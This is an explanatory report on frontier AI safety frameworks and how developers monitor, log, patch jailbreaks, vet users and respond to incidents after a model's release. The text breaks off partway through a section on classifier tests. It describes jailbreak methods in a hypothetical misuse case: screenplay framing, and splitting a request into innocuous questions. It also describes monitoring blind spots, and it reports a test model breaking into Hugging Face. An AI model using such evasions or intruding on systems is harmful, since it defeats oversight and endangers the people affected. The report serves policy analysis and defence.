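# Monitoring, incident response, background checks and log retention in frontier AI safety frameworks

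## What safety frameworks are and what they promise after release

A safety framework is a published policy on how an AI developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks deal with help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks, and with models that can act on their own or automate AI research.

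The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of these documents. In its example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use such a weapon, the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time. Tests before release mostly settle whether the condition is met, but much of the promised response only begins at release and lasts as long as anyone can use the model. Someone has to watch for misuse, keep records, repair the weaknesses that outsiders find, check who gets special access, and act when something goes badly wrong.

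### How the frameworks began and spread

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first company to try it, and version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy followed the structure of the US government's biosafety levels, which govern the handling of dangerous biological materials. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was classed as ASL-2. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in advance and promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than the protections their level required.

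OpenAI adopted its own framework the same year. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments extended the practice from a few companies to sixteen signatories. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

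*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, contains eight numbered commitments, all voluntary. Signatories set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated and explain how they will stay below them. In the extreme case, they agree not to develop or deploy the model at all. The text covers little of what happens after release. It includes safeguards against insider threats and incentives for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but nothing about how long to keep logs, how fast to fix a reported weakness or what to do in an emergency. Companies have had to settle these points individually.

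Four more companies signed later. Of the twenty, twelve have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR had already counted twelve in March 2025, in an earlier edition of its survey, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the documents change, still covered twelve developers in September 2026. METR's index page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework at Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, or at DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two large Chinese developers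 that never signed.

The older frameworks have meanwhile changed in substance. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The current version, 3.4, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. As these promises weaken, safety depends more on what companies do while people are using the models.

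### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it or the developer can no longer rule out that it has. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon; other companies word theirs differently. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or limiting who may use it. Single safeguards fail too often to rely on, so developers combine several. Anthropic now uses the name ASL-3 for one such set of deployment and security protections, which it first applied in May 2025.

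A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. For example, a user who is refused a poison recipe might ask for the same steps as dialogue in a novel, or split the request into a dozen innocent-looking questions. A universal jailbreak works across many questions, so thousands of people can copy it once one person has found it.

A classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks prohibited content, much as a spam filter does with email. Real-time monitoring means running such checks while the model is still producing its answer. Asynchronous monitoring means reviewing stored conversations afterwards, so it depends on logs. A log is the stored record of a prompt and its answer, along with details such as the account and the time. Log retention means keeping logs for a set period so that someone can examine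 them later. Some business customers want zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. A hospital that feeds patient notes to a model might insist on it.

Trusted access gives vetted users a version of a model with some safeguards relaxed. In 2023, Anthropic gave the example of cancer research, where a few vetted researchers might need biology capabilities that could also do harm. Remediation means fixing a weakness after someone has discovered it, for example by retraining a classifier or banning the accounts that exploited it. A serious incident is an event grave enough to trigger a company's emergency procedure or a legal duty to report, though the legal threshold varies from law to law. Examples could include evidence that a user got real help towards an attack, or the theft of a model's weights (the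 numbers that make up the trained system).

### Five duties and one misuse attempt

The duties that apply after release are to monitor use, keep records, fix jailbreaks, vet people and respond to incidents. Anthropic's first policy already included nearly all of these among its deployment measures for future ASL-3 models. The company committed to run classifiers against attempts at catastrophic misuse, have inputs and outputs kept for at least 30 days, limit risky capabilities to vetted users, patch reported vulnerabilities promptly, and take part in a process for disclosing incidents to other developers. Logging and monitoring would also cover the company's own staff and research runs, partly to catch AI systems attempting unexpected actions in the real world.

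A hypothetical case shows why the duties belong together. Suppose a man with some training in biology opens an account and asks a model for help making a toxin. The model refuses. He then finds a prompt on a forum that presents the request as a scene from a screenplay, and this time the model starts to answer. A classifier identifies the partial response as prohibited, stops it and flags the account.

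One flag proves little, since a real screenwriter might have triggered it. An investigator at the company therefore opens the stored conversations and finds thirty earlier ones. The model refused in most of them but answered in four, because the man had asked narrow questions that each looked harmless. Real-time checks on single answers had missed the pattern, which is visible only when someone reads the conversations together. If the man had worked under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, the investigator might have had little more than the flag.

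Engineers then use the logs to reproduce the attack. They try the screenplay prompt on other forbidden questions and it works on most of them, which makes it a universal jailbreak. They retrain the classifier, ban the account and run the prompt again to make sure it now fails. They also search the logs for similar wording and find eleven more accounts that had tried it.

Whether this is a serious incident depends on what the four answers contained, which the company can learn only from its records. If the answers gave the man real help, the company starts its emergency procedure and brings in senior staff. It may have to call the police, and in some places it must report to a regulator by a deadline.

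The company needs to vet both users with trusted access and its own staff. If the man had held trusted access, the classifier would have been looser for his account or switched off, and the company would have had to rely on its earlier check of his identity and purpose. The investigator reads private conversations and the engineers can change the filters, so a dishonest employee could let the man through or warn him.

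### Four kinds of statement

Frameworks mix binding commitments with non-binding statements, often in the same paragraph, so a non-binding statement quoted out of context is easily mistaken for a promise.

Some sentences in the frameworks are plain promises. "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months," Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy. A Risk Report is the company's recurring public assessment of its models' risks and the safeguards in place, so anyone can check whether one has appeared on time. The company has bound itself to promises of this kind, but whether anyone else can enforce them is a separate question.

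A public goal is less binding than a commitment. The same policy requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic undertakes to grade its own progress publicly, so it can miss a goal without breaking its word if it reports the miss. The word "will" does not reliably distinguish commitments from goals. One column of a table in the policy lists things that Anthropic "will" do, including logging all critical AI development work inside the company, a state it calls "eyes on everything". A footnote describes the column as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, and the table's introduction names the Roadmap as one of those places, so readers have to check the original to see how firm that "will" is.

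Other passages only give examples of what a company might do. xAI's Risk Management Framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, outlined "thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize", so nothing xAI does could contradict it. Real promises can also contain examples. In 2023 Anthropic wrote of newly discovered vulnerabilities that "we commit to mitigate or patch it promptly", and added in brackets, after an "e.g.", half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. Because the fraction only illustrates promptness, Anthropic could drop it without withdrawing the promise. Zhu borrows a rule from legal drafting that helps with such cases. Items after "for example" are illustrations, whereas a list that opens with "including" guarantees at least the items it names.

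Descriptions of current practice are the hardest statements to classify. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it and its distribution partners "currently use a classifier model to identify harmful user prompts". This described how Anthropic was, in September 2023, meeting the previous sentence's requirement for some form of detection and enforcement. Zhu counts present-tense statements as commitments of the strongest grade because policy documents usually state standing commitments that way. That seems too generous, because a company that changes its practice can always say it was only describing the old one. It is safer to treat a description as a promise only where another sentence commits the company to it. Anthropic's current policy has such a sentence for Risk Reports, which commits Anthropic to keep its practices in line with the safeguards a report describes or else track and report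 noteworthy changes.

Any quotation from a framework also needs a date, because commitments change between versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The exact share is uncertain because AI models did much of the classification and no second person repeated it. Reclassifying a sample with other models changed the share by several percentage points, but these changes were still by far the most common.

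### Voluntary policies and legal duties

Most frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still calls its policy a "voluntary framework", but some laws now require developers to have one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large frontier developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) defines a large developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar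 year. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the EU AI Act, must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both regimes and New York's RAISE Act grew partly out of the companies' own policies. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so similar sentences from the same company can carry different legal weight depending on which document they appear in.

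## Linking each duty to a capability threshold

Many of a developer's duties apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold. To know whether a company must vet the users it exempts from its filters, for example, a reader has to find the relevant threshold and then find out who decided whether the model had reached it.

### The steps from testing to release

The procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes down to five steps.

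1. Anthropic's specialists evaluate the model, sometimes with outside testers. For biology, they might measure how much further people with a science degree get in planning a weapon when the model helps them.
2. The specialists compare the results with the thresholds and write down whether they believe the model has crossed one.
3. Anthropic applies the safeguards that the policy pairs with that threshold.
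4. The specialists document the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk in a Risk Report. Because these reports do not accompany every release, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model that it uses only internally and that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days from reaching that conclusion.
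5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI divides the work similarly. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the people who approve a release are also responsible for its commercial success.

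Most disputes arise at the second step. Tests rarely show clearly whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so it matters a great deal what the company does when it is unsure. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests fixed in advance. Since October 2024, the company has had to argue that a model is far enough below a threshold. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, if it could not make that argument, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who also judges whether that burden has been met.

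### How Anthropic's policy changed

In 2023, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set specific measures for ASL-3, such as classifiers and a fixed period of log retention. An auditor with access to the company could have verified most of them.

Within a year, Anthropic had trouble following such precise rules. Its policy page lists four ways it fell short of the letter of version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tests without amending the policy, although the wording was ambiguous about whether it had to. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required for larger models. Anthropic judged that these lapses had not made its models meaningfully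 less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, therefore replaced the ASL-3 list with seven results that Anthropic had to demonstrate. The company had to model the threats, build several layers of defence, test them with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), fix compromises quickly, monitor whether the system stayed within the accepted level of risk, justify any looser version for trusted users, and show that these protections still held when another company hosted the model. Log retention remained only among the examples of how to achieve some of these results.

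The specifics moved to the policy page, where Anthropic described four planned layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, asynchronous monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It called these descriptions "non-binding", saying this would let it adapt its safeguards as it learned more. That is a fair point, since a company could meet every item on the 2023 list and still run a classifier that anyone could fool. But the new criteria are much harder to check from outside than a yes-or-no requirement such as keeping logs for a stated number of days. Whether Anthropic fixes jailbreaks fast enough to prevent a meaningful rise in catastrophic risk depends on its own estimate of the risk.

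Two smaller revisions followed. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state build weapons, and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped the commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before models reached the current one. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before Anthropic first had to meet it.

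Version 3.0, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy has a table that lists each dangerous capability, with Anthropic's own plans for it in one column and industry-wide recommendations in another.

The second and third columns of the table can differ widely, as the first row, on known types of chemical and biological weapon, shows. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers, access controls for exempted users, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses) and threat intelligence. The standard in the industry column is instead a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly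 more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it. In addition to arguing that pausing alone would be dangerous, Anthropic justifies the new design on the grounds that a fixed list of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed for amendment, and earlier versions warned that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. Still, a clause about possible exceptions is a weak answer to people who took a job at Anthropic because of its headline promise to pause.

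Anthropic has also kept rewording the thresholds. Version 3.3, in May 2026, changed the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report concluded that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant actors but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the new wording better matches the threat it has in mind, a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists. In October, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap still used the older wording in a passage about potential advances in the coming months, so someone who reads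 only the Roadmap could think the duty begins earlier than it does.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. He expects any leading company to change or get around a threshold that a model technically crosses if the model seems harmless, and companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short. He thinks thresholds can sometimes loosen on good evidence, but that the bar for loosening them should be much higher when a model is about to cross one. This seems right, because an if-then commitment is meant to settle the response before there is a product to sell, and a company that changes the threshold as a model approaches it loses much of that benefit.

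Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but the update did not replace the policy or its thresholds. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, is still current.

### Thresholds at other companies

In the April 2025 edition of its framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. For biology and cybersecurity, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough for Critical models, so it committed to halting further development until it had.

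OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI also made internal monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. This new trigger is easy to apply because engineers only have to compare two models, but it does not specify the harm that the monitoring should prevent. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published a finished replacement by early December, so the table below uses the 2025 edition.

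Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company prepares a safety case (an argument that the safeguards are adequate), which a governance body must accept before general release. Microsoft rates models from low to critical risk in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and requires safeguards at the upper two levels. Amazon sets critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

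Meta's February 2025 framework differs in that its main response comes before release. Meta would restrict a high-risk model to a small group of researchers until the company had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. The framework therefore attaches few post-release duties to either risk level. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological or chemical weapons. This limit measures how well the filters and refusals work, but not how dangerous the model would be without them.

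The table shows which measures each framework links to each capability threshold. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework and the 2025 editions of the others, several of which may have changed since. An empty cell means the framework links no measure of that kind to the threshold, although the company may have one elsewhere.

| Company and threshold | Monitoring | Logs | Jailbreaks | Vetting | Incidents |
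|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | Classifiers, threat intelligence | | Red-teaming and bug bounties | Access controls for exempted users | |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Same, for more kinds of use | | Same | Same | |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Account of practices in Risk Reports | | | | |
| Anthropic: automated research | AI analysis of internal records | Central logs of critical AI development | Internal red-teaming that outperforms bug bounties | | |
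| OpenAI: High (biology, cybersecurity) | Usage monitoring, as an example | | | Trust-based access, as an example | |
| OpenAI: Critical | | | | | |
| Google DeepMind: misuse levels | Misuse filtering and detection, as appropriate | | | | Response protocols, as appropriate |
| Meta: high and critical | | | | | |
| xAI: limit on harmful answers | Input and output filters | | | | |
| Microsoft: high and critical | Abuse monitoring | | Remediation of reported concerns | Trusted users during phased release | Channels for reporting |
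| Amazon: critical thresholds | Input and output filters | | Remediation through incident response | | Escalation and response procedures |

Investigators cannot work without records, but the column for logs has only one entry, which covers Anthropic's own AI development and not customers' conversations. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the other columns are weaker commitments than they appear, because both companies list these measures as examples or options and could satisfy the text with others.

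### The precaution of May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help a novice build a biological weapon, as it had for every earlier model. It had not established that the model could do this. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under the older ASL-2 standard.

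Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough from every threshold for ASL-2 to suffice, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that nothing stronger was necessary. A model of uncertain ability fits neither description well, so Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it had crossed a threshold. The disruption was fairly small, since the new classifiers targeted a narrow range of weapons-related requests and mainly inconvenienced some legitimate biologists. Waiting for proof could have left a dangerous model without the stronger filters for months.

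This was the if-then structure working as its designers intended, except that Anthropic met the standard partly by relaxing it eight days earlier. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Before then, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones under a state's control. Anthropic argues in its changelog that the bioweapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a single thief could post the weights online and give everyone an unguarded copy.

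In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### Automated research and "eyes on everything"

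The current research threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress has doubled in speed (or Anthropic expects it to), automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The new pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

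Doubling the rate means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. Suppose an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows ninefold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so a year at double speed has to bring roughly an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce far less, since twice the effort does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

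Anthropic has clarified this test twice since February 2026. In April it specified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out cases where AI merely prevents a slowdown. For example, the threshold is not met if progress would have halved without AI tools but holds steady with them. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to capture the start of a runaway process in which AI builds better AI. It admits that this has proved difficult to define.

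By then the estimates were already close to the threshold. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR had seen the private version and calculated that the report's own figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

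METR published its broader estimate on 5 November. As summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range runs from well below the threshold to well above it. Outsiders cannot narrow it much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

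Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document of test results that accompanies the model), dated the day before the filing, this model probably does not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the whole company.

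The policy pairs this threshold with a list of measures. One of them, "eyes on everything", would have AI search the central development logs for threats and suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's Roadmap dates this measure to 1 January 2027, 52 days after the filing. Anthropic had thought it plausible that its systems would reach the threshold as soon as early 2027, and had expected to achieve most of its goals by then, but its systems reached the threshold before the Roadmap date.

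Anthropic did not break a promise on 10 November, because this was only a public goal and was not yet due. The goal is also modestly worded, as "moving toward" the state, whereas the policy's table describes Anthropic as achieving it. But the order of events defeats the purpose of pairing a safeguard with a threshold. This safeguard is supposed to catch an AI system or an employee interfering with the development of the next model, and that risk grows as AI does more of the research.

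Other measures on the same list were further along. In October Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had beaten the best human entry from its bug bounties in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company had only moderate confidence in February, when it set the goal of outperforming the bounty hunters. Anthropic also considered its first experiments in extreme security broadly complete, though these were prototypes and it had only begun to put the resulting controls into production. Part of the monitoring plan was also in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. This is real progress, but an insider could still exploit any use that isn't recorded.

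It is less clear which other commitments the November declaration triggered. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the research threshold, and several of its strongest promises depend on this term. If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must obtain an outside review. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. These promises depend on a particular model, but the declaration is about a rate of progress, and Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models Anthropic has in mind. The company could reasonably say that no existing model is highly capable yet. A critic could answer that a company has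 too much room for choice if it can meet the threshold without any model meeting it.

On 30 November Anthropic went further than its listed plans required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Since April the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit, so the pause is voluntary and Anthropic can presumably end it whenever it chooses. The pause also applies to general release, while the research threshold mostly concerns what AI does inside the company.

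### The missing threshold for cyberattacks

Version 3.4's table has four rows: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None sets a threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The automated research row mentions weapons development as an example of a field where fast progress could be dangerous, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research in that row. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 did list cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but they set no firm threshold either.

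One likely reason is that the policy covers catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means dangers on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A ransomware attack on a hospital could kill people without coming near that scale. Mowshowitz understands this argument but still finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats in the Risk Reports. The objection has merit, because Anthropic deals with cyber misuse in practice. In its Roadmap, Anthropic reports coordinated and sophisticated attempts to use its systems for espionage. One of its goals, also due on 1 January 2027, is to investigate attacks with almost no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

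Anthropic restricts cyber misuse through its Usage Policy, which customers accept. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, extends the company's restrictions and safeguards to new ways of breaking widely used encryption. A usage rule can protect people as well as a threshold does while the company enforces it. But under the bioweapons row of the table, Anthropic must keep its protections at least as strong as they are and report changes, while the table sets no such minimum for cyber protections. The table also gives no level of hacking ability at which Anthropic must add safeguards, so outsiders have no threshold for judging whether it acted too late.

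OpenAI does have such a line, and in August 2026 it led the company to pause work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. But the line did not help with another unreleased model, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

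## Monitoring models in use

### What companies commit to

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic had to satisfy a monitoring criterion before it could release a model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that it was operating "within the accepted risk range", and to set up a process for reviewing performance "on a reasonable cadence". For example, Anthropic could have decided before release that its bug bounty should turn up no more than two universal jailbreaks a quarter, and then checked the count every month. Choosing the measure in advance matters because a company that chooses it after seeing the data can usually find one that makes its performance look good. But the criterion contains no numbers, and Anthropic was free to choose the evidence, the acceptable range and the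 cadence.

In its current policy, Anthropic commits instead to classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", a 2025 system with published test results that outsiders can use for comparison. However, a classifier as robust as that system can still fail against attackers who have improved since. Anthropic also promises to assess the jailbreak threat continually, but does not specify what result would count as a bad one.

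OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats monitoring as one possible argument for releasing a High model. OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims: that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that only trustworthy people have access, or that monitors will stop or catch malicious users before their misuse reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm". Relying on monitoring means accepting that some harmful answers will get through and trying to catch the people who receive them in time. OpenAI suggests sensible ways to test this, such as measuring what share of misuse each monitor detects, timing how quickly staff respond, and counting how many accounts a red-teamer can open before anyone notices. But these tests are in an appendix that OpenAI labels illustrative, so it hasn't promised to run any of them. The examples also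 don't cover Critical models, and Astra became OpenAI's first on 1 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level needs stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind lists "misuse filtering and detection" among the measures it takes "as appropriate". xAI gives even less detail. It names input and output filters and otherwise relies on the one-in-twenty limit on restricted questions, which it can measure on a fixed test set without monitoring its users. None of the four companies commits to monitoring a particular share of its traffic or to acting on a flag within a particular time.

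### How the layers work

Much of the published detail about monitoring comes from Anthropic. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic arranged the checks in sequence so that each could catch attempts the previous one had missed.

Access controls come first and determine which version of a model a person can reach, and with which filters. This usually depends on vetting, but sometimes on the choice of product. According to a security practitioner's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifier coverage. Access controls use almost no computing power and keep out people the company already distrusts. They don't prevent misuse by a new customer with a clean record or a thief using someone else's account, and the checks can delay legitimate researchers.

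Real-time classifiers check the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's design updates the risk score with every token (a word or part of one), so the system can stop an answer partway through. Because the classifier is a separate model, a trick that gets the main model to answer won't necessarily get past the classifier. But the classifier has to judge very quickly, usually from a single conversation. Running it on every request is expensive, and each false alarm blocks a real customer.

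If a developer sets a classifier to block more requests, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set a larger "safety margin" than for its other models. It deliberately has the classifiers block some harmless requests, and some low-risk ones with both good and bad uses, to be more confident that nothing dangerous gets through. A network administrator who asks whether a newly published flaw affects her own servers might get a refusal, because an attacker could ask the same question.

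Nobody is waiting for the result of asynchronous monitoring, so the developer can use larger and slower models. Anthropic's plan suggested having a cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku, at the time) scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Asynchronous monitoring can pick up subtler signs of misuse than a real-time filter, but only after the user has the answer. It is also limited to what the company has stored, so it depends on how long the company keeps its records.

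The search for new jailbreaks overlaps with this work but targets techniques rather than users. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it used more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreak attempts, paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, and hired other firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. Together, these methods should find most techniques that people share or sell, but they are much less likely to find one that a careful attacker keeps private and uses sparingly. Engineers can use each discovery to retrain the classifiers.

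The last step is to act against accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, says that people who break or circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access. Banning an account takes little effort and works well against people who have a lot to lose, such as a business that has built its product on the model. Someone who opened an account with false details can open another, so OpenAI's framework lists stopping banned users from creating new accounts at scale as a possible safeguard. A banned attacker also learns that someone has noticed, so investigators may hold off until they know how many accounts are involved.

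### What tests of classifiers have found

Real-time classifiers are the best-documented layer of monitoring. In the original Constitutional Classifiers study, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals (the most tightly controlled chemical-weapons agents). The researchers had a language model write many example conversations, both allowed and prohibited, and trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers.

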